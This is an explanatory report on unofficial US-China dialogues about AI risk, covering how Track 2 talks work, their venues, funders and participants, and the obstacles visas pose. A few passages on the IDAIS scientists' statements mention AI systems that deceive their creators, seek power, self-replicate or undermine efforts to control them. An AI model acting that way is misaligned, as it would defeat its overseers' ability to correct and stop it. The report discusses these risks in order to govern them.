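# Unofficial talks between rival states on AI risk: venue, format and the balance of power

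## What is Track 2 diplomacy, and why is it used for AI risk?

Track 2 diplomacy is discussion between experts, scholars and former officials from rival states who do not represent their governments. It began as a way to work on border disputes and other deep-seated conflicts, and now covers subjects from nuclear disarmament to climate change. Since at least 2019, it has also covered the risks of artificial intelligence. Most participants in the AI meetings are American or Chinese, though some of the best-known meetings take place in third countries.

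The tracks differ in who takes part and whom they represent. Track 1 refers to official talks, in which representatives speak under their governments' instructions and can make commitments on their behalf. The government dialogue on AI that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume is Track 1. Track 2 talks include no serving officials. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join outside experts but take part in a personal capacity.

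Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, named the practice Track Two, reasoning that official diplomacy could be called Track One. The phrase appeared in print in 1981 in "Foreign Policy According to Freud", an article he wrote with William Davidson for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Jones (2015), in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, quotes Montville's definition of it as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" that aims to find strategies, influence opinion and organize people and resources to help resolve the conflict. Peter Jones, a former official who runs such dialogues, doubts that any definition can cover every case, because participants range from people far removed from official life to people close to ministers. He also regrets the word "diplomacy", because the participants, unlike diplomats, do not represent states.

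In the 1960s, before the term "Track 2" existed, the former Australian diplomat John Burton ran workshops on a border dispute between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, according to *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021) from CIPS, a policy centre in Ottawa. Burton expected officials to defend fixed positions, so he instead invited "influentials", people close to power who could take ideas back to the decision-makers. A facilitator steered them away from bargaining and towards analysing the dispute together. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, recommends much the same for AI, with participants investigating a shared technical problem rather than negotiating over it.

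In practice, these categories are not always distinct. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes that people often call Tracks 1.5 and 2 "back channel" diplomacy. Jones, writing in the magazine Canadian Government Executive, insists that Track 2 is different from a back channel because people in a back channel act on their government's instructions, however quietly, while people in Track 2 have none. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a funder's account of grants for such talks, mentions an official who took part in US-China talks on AI and biology, even though the funder counts those talks as Track 2.

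### How a dialogue runs

Guidance for organisers and published details of several dialogues suggest that Track 2 processes follow a common sequence, though Jones warns that no two are the same.

Foundations and some governments have traditionally paid for Track 2 talks, and the sums are small by the standards of foreign policy. Founders Pledge lists $100,000 for a US-China AI dialogue organised by Brookings, a Washington think tank, and €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risk. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grant page lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists. Jones says recipients should refuse any money that comes with conditions and tell everyone where their funding came from.

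The convenor invites the participants, sets the agenda with them and arranges the meeting. It can be an outside party, as in Burton's workshops, or a pair of institutions, one from each side. Brookings, for example, has run its dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing for seven years. IDAIS is convened by a dedicated organisation, the Safe AI Forum, which began inside the research group FAR.AI and then became an independent non-profit (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

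Organisers next decide whom to invite, which raises what Jones calls the autonomy dilemma. Well-connected people can get a hearing from officials but tend to think like them, while people without connections think more freely but aren't known or trusted in government. Jones offers no solution beyond being aware of the problem. For AI, Guest and colleagues favour a mainly technical group with mixed views about the rival country. They expect the Chinese participants to have closer government ties than the Americans, which may limit what they can say. Organisers may keep the guest list from the public, though Guest and colleagues doubt that they could or should keep it from governments.

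The two sides need to agree on an agenda before they meet. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (summer 2026), the former US official Ryan Hass calls the Biden administration's one attempt at an official AI dialogue with China "shambolic", because the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda. An unofficial agenda might cover how developers test a model before release, or which uses of AI both countries should rule out. Some of the work is on vocabulary. Founders Pledge credits the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with helping the two sides reach a common understanding of "autonomy", an important term in discussions of weapons.

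The sessions are closed and usually follow the Chatham House Rule, under which "participants are free to use the information received" but may not reveal who said it, the speaker's affiliation, or who else was present. For example, a participant could write that someone had proposed a joint list of forbidden military uses, but could not say that a Tsinghua professor had made the proposal or had attended. Organisers who want stricter confidentiality can hold the meeting off the record.

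The Rule protects speakers from the press more than from states. Founders Pledge interviewed organisers and reports that each side expects the other to brief its government and gather intelligence on who defers to whom. Nearly all the organisers interviewed praised meeting in person. Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more candidly in side conversations, several of them over drinks.

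Some dialogues end with a joint text. Guest and colleagues argue that if each side holds back on safety because it assumes the other will not reciprocate, a public statement that experts in both countries are worried can weaken that assumption. But participants may also haggle over the text. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, joined several such meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report from that September, Sacks says participants speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus.

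After the talks, participants report back at home, for example by briefing officials in confidence, sending a memo or writing an article. Practitioners call getting ideas into government this way "transfer", and USIP considers some connection to the formal policy process necessary for success.

### What governments get out of it

R. David Edelman, a former US official now at MIT, has taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue throughout its seven years. He tells Hass that Track 2 lets people explore where US and Chinese policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". Suppose an American scholar suggests that the two states warn each other of serious AI accidents. If the Chinese participants reject the idea, no government official has been rebuffed. If it leaks, the US government can truthfully say it never made the offer. If they like it, officials can take it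 up as their own.

Governments use Track 2 talks too. Military talks between the United States and China broke off in 2022, when Sarah Beran was the top China official on the National Security Council. She told NPR that the US side floated ideas for restarting them in Track 2 meetings, then negotiated over those ideas through formal channels. The military talks resumed after a summit in 2023, but Beran's account does not establish that they would have stayed suspended without the Track 2 meetings.

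Deniability also has a drawback, because a foreign government may not believe the denial. In his *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Shultz recalls worrying as US secretary of state that unofficial initiatives would confuse others about the US position. More than once he had his department tell a foreign government "in no uncertain terms" that the United States had nothing to do with such an initiative. Suspicion of unofficial diplomacy goes back at least to 1799, when Congress passed the Logan Act after a private citizen had gone to Paris to discuss relations with France. The act made unauthorised dealings of that kind a crime. After he left office, Shultz came to support Track 2 as a way to explore options "without committing anyone to anything".

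He also had more time by then, and Edelman's other argument for Track 2 is about time. Serving officials, Edelman says, cannot sit through "100-hour dialogues" or write 50-page studies of every element of a problem. Outsiders can, and they may come back with options that busy officials would not have thought of. Edelman and Shultz both speak as participants, so they are not neutral judges of how good those options are. Edelman says Track 2 can never offer better access than official talks, and he hopes only that it supplies better ideas than would otherwise be available.

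### The risks both sides discuss

Misuse of AI by people outside any government is the easiest common ground, since neither state has an interest in defending it. A criminal or terrorist group could use AI to break into computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure, or to make a biological weapon that would otherwise be beyond its skills. Hass thinks the cyber threat was more pressing for both governments in mid-2026, while Edelman says the Chinese, among others, have raised the biological threat.

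Loss of human control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and they cannot correct or stop it. Accidental military escalation means that an error or misreading involving military AI draws the two states into a conflict neither wanted.

The two sides' concerns partly overlap. Sacks hears "a sense of shared vulnerability" in the meetings she attends. But NPR found that US officials are more concerned with cyber weaknesses and loss of control, while Chinese officials are more concerned with the stability of their regime and making their own hardware. Experts told NPR that this difference also affects the unofficial talks and has lowered expectations of concrete results.

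### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

People who argue for these dialogues often point to the Cold War, when Americans and Soviets discussed their nuclear weapons. Edelman also draws this parallel, but he notes that it fails in one respect, because states built and controlled nuclear weapons, while AI was largely invented by private companies with help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it. An official may therefore know less about the newest systems than an engineer at the company that made them. Strictly intergovernmental talks generally leave companies out, but unofficial meetings can include their engineers. Government and companies are less separate in China, where, as Guest and colleagues note, the government probably has more influence over firms and universities and has helped to fund a leading developer of AI models.

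AI also changes so quickly that a group meeting every few months may find that the systems it discussed last time are no longer the ones that matter. Edelman finds it telling that people in Beijing now complain, as people in Washington have for years, that the technology is moving faster than their government. The other side's claims about AI are also harder to check than claims about missiles. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a data centre, but they reveal little about the software running inside the data centre.

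Another difficulty is that safety knowledge can help a competitor. Some techniques make an AI model both safer and more useful, whereas a better lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the answers that people prefer. This makes the model easier to steer, and therefore safer, but also more useful to whoever owns it, possibly including a rival's armed forces.

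Guest and Williams also worry that participants might reveal how advanced their country's systems are, or weaknesses that a rival could exploit. It is less clear whether such disclosure would also speed up a race. One formal model they cite, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, implies that more disclosure makes a race more dangerous. In a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this is true only where a small lead greatly raises the chance of getting the new technology first. Both models rest on strong assumptions about how developers behave.

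Their answer is to choose topics carefully. Participants can compare national regulations, or lessons from testing models before release, without revealing how to build anything. They prefer technical methods that add little to a system's general usefulness, such as ways to detect abnormal model behavior. This makes meetings easier to defend to a security-minded government, but it leaves out some of the safety work that participants might most want to share.

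The value of a particular dialogue therefore depends on who can attend, who is advantaged by the arrangements, and who listens afterwards. Its published statement, if there is one, will not settle these questions. An agenda on frontier AI is of limited use if the people who build it stay away, or if those who come cannot speak freely. The place, language, funding or choice of convenor may favour one side. Some participants told NPR in September 2026 that the Trump administration was less engaged with these dialogues than its predecessors had been.

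## Which unofficial AI dialogues have met, where, and with whom?

It is about half true that unofficial talks on AI take place in neutral countries, although they have that reputation and some organisers describe their own meetings that way. The table lists meetings between Chinese and Western experts for which the place and rough date are public. A dash marks a detail missing from the main public accounts.

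| Date | Place | Convenors | Funders | Participants | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and October 2023 | Geneva, Switzerland | Shaikh Group | — | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere; experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions | None known |
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford, UK | Four senior computer scientists (first IDAIS meeting) | — | Mostly academic scientists | Joint statement |
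| February 2024 | Munich, Germany | Brookings and Tsinghua | Berggruen Institute, Minderoo Foundation | Experts on national security and technology | Glossary, starting with six terms |
| March 2024 | Beijing, China | IDAIS | — | Scientists, policy experts, Chinese AI executives | Joint statement |
| May 2024 | Thailand | — | — | Former officials and other experts on military AI | Press interviews |
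| September 2024 | Venice, Italy | Safe AI Forum with the Berggruen Institute (IDAIS) | — | Scientists and policy experts, joined by former heads of state | Joint statement |
| July 2025 | Shanghai, China | Safe AI Forum with two Shanghai research institutes (IDAIS) | Packard Foundation (2025 grant for the series) | Scientists, policy experts, people from AI companies | Joint statement |
| July 2025 | Shanghai, China | Concordia AI with Carnegie and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua | — | People from industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations | None known |
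| October 2025 | Beijing, China | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and China-U.S. Green Fund | — | Former officials, academics, think-tank and industry experts | Consensus agreement |
| Summer 2026 (several) | Shanghai and Beijing, China | — | — | American and Chinese experts | None known |

Of the third countries in the table, only Switzerland is neutral in its foreign policy. Britain, Germany and Italy belong to NATO, and Thailand is a US treaty ally. Chinese participants may still accept these places as favouring neither side, which is presumably what organisers mean when they call them neutral.

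### Brookings and Tsinghua

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their dialogue on AI in national security in 2019. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, funded it. In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a Brookings progress report from spring 2024, the American side says the teams had met regularly "in neutral countries" through two US administrations and a pandemic. The only place it names is Munich, where the teams held their ninth meeting on 18 February 2024.

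The teams wanted to learn how each country decides where to use AI in its security systems, and whether the two could accept common limits. After five years they reported agreement on a few points. They agreed that weapons that use AI should operate under appropriate human oversight or control and comply with the laws of war, including the rules that attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and that harm to civilians must not be excessive for the military gain. They also agreed that humans must keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons, as the two governments did later in 2024.

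These are agreements between two groups of experts, and most are very general. Both governments already say they accept the laws of war. Defining "appropriate" human control of a particular weapon is much harder, and the two teams found that they first needed to understand what each other's terms meant.

The two teams began a glossary and discussed its first six entries in Munich: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published rather than trying to write joint ones. A joint definition might have been vague enough for both teams to accept but told officials very little. A comparison can show whether a weapon that Washington regards as autonomous would also count as autonomous in Beijing, which the two governments would need to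 know before agreeing to restrict such weapons.

The 2024 progress report also proposed an agenda for the official talks that were about to start. It went well beyond weapons to include cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and electrical grids, and the use of AI to help develop and release dangerous pathogens. The teams also asked which channel the two governments should use to clarify who made a fabricated video, and why, when it shows an American candidate and originates in China, or the reverse.

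In the Brookings podcast from Geneva, Ryan Hass says that some rounds of the dialogue seemed to achieve nothing, while others made major progress. R. David Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust, and that the wider political relationship has been a constant obstacle.

For most of its existence, the dialogue was kept out of public view. According to the 2024 report, both sides worked "with discretion", partly to help their governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. By the summer of 2026 they were willing to discuss it publicly, and Edelman appeared with Xiao Qian, his Chinese counterpart, at the UN disarmament research institute's conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva. That session was a public one about the dialogue, so it does not count as a closed meeting in Switzerland.

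Xiao, the deputy director of CISS, had set out her own views that May, around the time of President Trump's visit to China. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, summarises them in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She thought a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred narrow subjects on which the two countries clearly share a risk. Her examples were technical exchanges on how to evaluate the safety of AI systems, scenario exercises run jointly or in parallel, work on terminology, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She also warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

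### The meeting in Thailand

A group of American and Chinese experts had already worked through a case very like the one Xiao describes. They met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* relies on two American participants: Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior US official who asked not to be named. Both spoke before the trip and asked the outlet to hold the story until the meeting was over.

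It is safer to assume that the Thailand meeting and the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings belong to separate series. Both groups discuss military AI and go back to about 2018 or 2019, but DefenseScoop names no convenor or funder for the Thailand meeting, and the work it describes is different. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams compared definitions that their governments had published, while the people who met in Thailand had been developing mutual definitions of their own and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons.

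The unnamed official says the Chinese participants came to the series wanting to agree on broad principles, and that the Americans used simulated cases to show that principles were not enough. In one role-play, between countries with invented names such as Green-Land and Blue-Land, a weapon from one country hits an aircraft from another and kills the pilot. Nobody ordered the attack; a fault in the algorithm caused it. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe that explanation in a relationship as tense as the one between the United States and China. To have any chance of proving an accident, a military would need to have done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency before deploying the weapon.

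The group then turned to testing. The official doubted that either country would let the other lead an investigation into an accident involving its military. The group was therefore trying to develop standards for responding to an incident, so that each side could trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of use until it had fixed the fault. The Americans hoped to finalise their proposed standards in Thailand. They had met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The group planned to discuss generative AI and chemical and biological weapons next.

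Here too, Shanahan says, the two sides misunderstood each other's terms when discussing lethal autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. Where the Americans said "system", the Chinese term might be translated as "platform".

During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested that a 75% safety level would be enough. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, he asked whether the result would be "One dead American?" The American who recounted the exchange says he may have been joking, and also calls him "a Chinese official". If he was a serving official, the meeting was Track 1.5 rather than Track 2, but the American may have been using the word loosely.

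The claim that the exercises gave Chinese participants new insight calls for some caution, because both witnesses are American and believe in the process. A Chinese participant might remember the sessions differently.

### The scientists' meetings

IDAIS brings together a different set of people, mostly computer scientists, and publishes a joint statement from each meeting. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

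The organisers' announcement, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), places that meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and lists the Ditchley Foundation as a partner. Some accounts place it at Bletchley Park instead, probably because the announcement came out on 31 October, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit there.

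The first statement reads like a draft for national regulators. The signatories wanted governments to require registration of AI models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and make developers of the most advanced models submit to independent audits. They called for "clear red lines" but did not say what these should be. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy at once. The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

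The scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 and recommended a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, or deceive their creators. The ban would also cover systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

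The signatories changed too. Of the 19 people who signed the first statement, four worked at Chinese institutions. In Beijing, 13 of the 25 signatories were Chinese experts or executives, among them the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) also notes that several industry representatives and leading policy experts attended the second meeting. Holding it in Beijing probably made it easier for them to come, although the organisers may simply have invited more of them.

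The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about how to enforce the red lines. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), sets out three proposals:

- International agreements on emergency preparedness, under which each country's AI safety authority would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, agreeing on "tripwires" and planning for emergencies.
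- A duty on developers to present a safety case, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe, before they release a model above a set level of capability. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release.
- Research into verification, so that states could check safety claims made by developers and possibly by other states.

In the statement in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the signatories also suggest penalties and incentives to get countries to comply, such as making access to markets depend on meeting global standards. This is a much stronger demand than any about national audits, because it asks states to put economic pressure on one another over AI safety.

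Western institutions supplied more of the signatures this time, and 12 of the 33 signatories were Chinese. The Chinese signatories included Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, and the Western ones included Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. One signatory came from a Singaporean government agency, so even IDAIS doesn't fit the definition of Track 2 perfectly.

IDAIS returned to China for its fourth meeting, in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, the country's main AI event. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists three demands in the resulting "Shanghai Consensus": developers should give assurances of safety, countries should commit to verifiable red lines on AI behaviour, and funders should invest in systems that are safe by design. The signatories included Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the American developer xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese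 developer StepFun. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, also took part and signed, so Concordia is not a detached observer.

Much of this repeats the earlier statements, as Concordia points out, but the description of the danger changed. The signatories wrote in 2023 that future AI systems might escape human control, and in 2025 that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

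Over the four meetings, the scientists increasingly asked for things that are harder for one country to deliver alone. A government can order registration and audits by itself, but it can't verify that a rival is respecting a red line unless the rival grants access or someone invents a way to check that requires little access. The change was gradual, since the 2023 statement already called for international coordination and the 2025 one still made demands of developers. The target of a third of research spending is not among the three main demands of 2025.

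### AI companies in Geneva

In the same month as the Ditchley Park meeting, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere attended a second round of talks with Chinese experts in Geneva. The first round was in July. Neither became public until the *Financial Times* reported them in January 2024.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* relays the *Financial Times* report under a misleading headline. The companies were American, apart from Cohere, which is Canadian, and the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024), which draws on the same report. Google DeepMind received a briefing on the talks but did not attend.

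People who built advanced models on one side met people who mostly studied or governed them on the other, which limited what the meetings could settle. One source told the *Financial Times* that international standards on AI safety would be impossible without agreement among "this group of actors", but the group did not include the largest Chinese companies, which would have to apply any such standards.

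The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the talks. The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the group's founder, Salman Shaikh, said the main aim was to draw attention to the "vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities" that people around the world share because of AI models. The participants discussed the risks of the technology and how to encourage investment in safety research. They planned further meetings on scientific and technical proposals for making AI systems fit each society's laws and values.

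The retellings differ on what the governments did. Il Sole 24 Ore cites a negotiator as saying that the organisers arranged the meetings after briefing the White House and British and Chinese officials. Firstpost says the talks "received support" from all of them. Briefing a government doesn't mean it supports the talks, so Il Sole 24 Ore's more modest account is the better one to rely on. The Chinese embassy in London said only that China supports efforts to discuss AI governance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment.

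### Broader dialogues that include AI

AI also comes up in dialogues that began with other subjects. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit involved in exchanges with China since 1972, runs several unofficial dialogues, including one on the digital economy. That dialogue held its eighth round in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025, with the China-U.S. Green Fund as its Chinese partner. The committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) says the participants discussed semiconductors, AI, 5G and 6G, as well as proposals for more communication between the two governments.

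The sessions were off the record, but the two delegations published a joint text with recommendations and a list of their members. Outsiders can therefore learn who took part and what they agreed on, but not who argued for what or which proposals failed.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also runs unofficial dialogues. Scott Kennedy, its China specialist, has taken part in a wide-ranging dialogue on economics that includes AI. In the NPR report carried by KPBS, he says such talks give each side a "road map" of the other's views and of how it might react in different scenarios. NPR does not say where that dialogue meets.

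In the same report, Samm Sacks calls the summer 2026 meetings in Shanghai and Beijing "very substantive" but does not say who convened them. Shanahan was still taking part in talks on military AI. He says China sees itself as an underdog in AI, but that he had begun to hear from the Chinese side that the subject was too important to put off until China caught up. The National Committee expected to hold its next meeting before the end of the year.

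### How many dialogues are there?

The best-known count comes from Concordia AI, which built a database of Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries for *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024. It found eight dialogues since 2022 that focused on AI, only two of them on the safety and governance of the most advanced systems. By comparison, the United States and China alone had more than 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects.

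The later figure is 12. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who writes about AI safety, gave it in an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk before the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026. He attributes the number to Concordia but doesn't give the date or method of the count. His sentence is about dialogues in the two years since the official talks of May 2024, so the figure might cover only those years. The earlier count started in 2022 and included Track 1.5 dialogues, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that four new dialogues had started.

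Both numbers also count dialogues rather than meetings, so the Brookings-Tsinghua series would count once, although it had met at least nine times by early 2024. The dialogues are less separate than a count suggests, because the same institutions take part in several of them. Tsinghua sent people to Geneva in 2023, is the Chinese partner in the Brookings series, and employs two of IDAIS's founders. In July 2025 two of its institutes, including CISS, joined Concordia AI in hosting a closed Shanghai workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The Berggruen Institute helped fund the Brookings dialogue and co-hosted IDAIS in Venice. If Tsinghua fell out of favour in Beijing, several of these dialogues could suffer at once.

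Most participants in the 2024 database were experts on foreign policy or the military, with fewer scientists, people from industry, and specialists in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. IDAIS is therefore unusual, although its published statements make it the most visible of the dialogues. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a paper from Oxford, suggests that international industry groups bring Chinese companies into their existing discussions or set up separate ones with them.

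People who join these dialogues may also be more hopeful than those who have negotiated with China officially. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety to rate 12 possible topics for government talks. The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly all 12 topics. These results are only suggestive, because there were just 13 respondents, found largely through Kimmel's own contacts.

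Russia is largely missing from the dialogues recorded here. No signatory of the first three IDAIS statements gave a Russian affiliation, and the meetings in the table were between Chinese and Western experts. Other unofficial AI dialogues may include Russians, but Concordia's database covers only China and the West, so it would leave out a meeting between, say, Americans and Russians. On official diplomacy, Concordia AI reported that Sun Chenghao, a Chinese expert at CISS, suggested in May 2026 extending the US-Chinese understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, including Russia.

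### Does the neutral-country pattern hold?

The claim that these talks meet on neutral ground holds fairly well up to September 2024, if "neutral" only means "outside the United States and China". Six of the seven meetings in the table up to that date took place in third countries, though only the two in Geneva were in a neutral state. Even "third country" is a slightly odd description for IDAIS, because British, other European and Canadian scientists were full participants, and some of them were in their own country when the group met near Oxford.

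Every meeting in the table since then has been in Beijing or Shanghai. No meeting in the table was in the United States, though some of the National Committee dialogue's seven earlier rounds, which the table does not cover, may have been.

The table covers only meetings that organisers chose to publicise or reporters found out about, which is not enough to conclude that the dialogues have moved to China. The Geneva meetings stayed secret for months, and the story from Thailand appeared only when the participants allowed it. Brookings has named the location of only one of its first nine meetings with Tsinghua. If the other eight also took place in third countries, as its description implies, third countries are well ahead in the overall count, though some of those meetings may have been online during the pandemic. The dialogue has continued since 2024, and its later closed meetings could have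 been held anywhere.

Meetings that produce a joint text are the easiest to find, and three of the five joint statements and agreements in the table came from meetings in China. The groups that publish little, such as the one that met in Thailand and the companies in Geneva, met in third countries. If other discreet groups do the same, China hosts a smaller share of the meetings than the public record suggests.

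## Why do organisers choose neutral countries?

Organisers of AI dialogues have said very little about why they meet where they do. Brookings gives no reason for meeting Tsinghua's experts in neutral countries, and the two Americans who described the Thailand meeting did not explain why it was held there. Most explanations are therefore inferences from the obstacles to meeting in the United States or China. Some of those obstacles are well documented, and several worsened in 2026.

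### The published advice

Guest and colleagues give the most direct advice on choosing a location. Ideally, they say, it should be neutral ground, meaning a place that nobody thinks gives one side more symbolic control. They expect this to make people more willing to attend and to speak freely. Their examples are Singapore and Switzerland, which both have fairly good relations with the United States and China. They also recommend a place that is easy to reach, which depends on visas as well as flights, and comfortable, so that participants are rested and feel appreciated. It should also offer chances to share meals and excursions.

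This advice rests on few sources. The four criteria come from three pages of Peter Jones's handbook, which draw on his experience of running Track 2 events. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that the handbook is mainly about violent conflicts, often between groups within a country, and that they have limited experience of AI safety dialogues. For historical evidence on access, they cite visa problems that sometimes kept scientists away from the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. They cite no comparison of similar dialogues in different places.

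Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the guide, was also organising such meetings. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page by FAR.AI, Heide helped to develop the first IDAIS meeting and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. None of the first four IDAIS meetings took place in Singapore or Switzerland, and two were in China. This is consistent with the guide, which treats neutrality as one consideration among several, but it suggests that organisers will give up neutrality for other things.

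One reason to choose a country may simply be that a partner has a suitable building there. The Ditchley Foundation runs the house where the first meeting took place, and the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, has its European base there.

### Getting into the United States

Chinese scholars need a visa to attend a meeting in the United States. The best-known case of a scholar losing one is that of Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations who regularly took part in unofficial talks. In January 2018, two FBI agents stopped him at a boarding gate in Los Angeles and crossed out his ten-year visa with a black pen. History News Network's *F.B.I. Bars Some China Scholars From Visiting U.S. Over Spying Fears* reproduces the start of the *New York Times* report on the case. In WJCT's *Visas Are The Newest Weapon In U.S.-China Rivalry*, an NPR story, an American academic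 recalls meeting Zhu at Track 2 dialogues and says he was useful because Chinese officials valued him.

IANS's *Some China scholars barred from US over spy fears* cites an April 2019 *Times* report that the United States had cancelled or begun reviewing the visas of as many as 30 Chinese professors, heads of institutes and policy experts over the past year. The FBI wanted to keep out academics it suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Well-connected policy experts are also the people Track 2 organisers most want to invite, so visa restrictions meant to stop spying can keep much of a guest list out of talks held in the United States.

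Some of these scholars could apply for a single-entry visa instead. Wang Wen, who ran a think tank in Beijing, lost his visa after attending a conference at the Carter Center in Atlanta and decided not to apply again. Applicants had to provide their addresses, phone numbers and 15 years of travel history, which he found too intrusive. GSRA's *National American University is latest for-profit chain to face financial turmoil* (2019) includes these details in an excerpt from the *Times* report, under an unrelated headline.

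By 2026, even a valid visa did not guarantee entry to the United States. In April, China's foreign ministry said that US border officers in Seattle had questioned about 20 Chinese scholars on their way to academic conferences and refused them entry. The US border agency had not responded when CNA published *China tells travellers to use caution after 'malicious' US border checks*. Global Times' *Chinese consulate warns Chinese nationals of arbitrary questioning, detention risks* (2026) relayed a similar warning about Honolulu airport, which a Chinese consulate issued in November. The consulate said officers there had searched travellers' devices, revoked their visas and detained them before deporting them.

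Sing Tao's *20名中國學者遭美機場盤查拒絕入境* (2026), a Hong Kong news report on the Seattle case, cites the Chinese embassy's incomplete count of nearly 300 citizens questioned and sent home between July 2021 and April 2024. All these accounts come from the Chinese government, and none mentions anyone travelling to a Track 2 meeting. Still, an organiser who invites Chinese experts to California has to consider the chance that some will be refused entry at the airport.

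Border problems may have affected one unofficial dialogue. From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese experts and officials held Track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons, mostly alternating between Beijing and Hawaii. Nobody from China's missile force came to the last session. Santoro and Gromoll, who both took part in the talks, discuss several possible reasons in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020). They think "customs and immigration issues" were a more likely cause than a protest against US sanctions, but they aren't certain.

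### Getting into and out of China

Americans have had trouble with Chinese visas too. Michael Pillsbury, a China specialist who advised President Trump, applied in March 2019 to attend a conference in Beijing and did not get a visa in time. *Scholar who advises Trump says China blocked his visa application* reports that when he raised this with a Communist Party official he knew, the official pointed to the *Times* article about the FBI. Pillsbury concluded that China was apparently retaliating.

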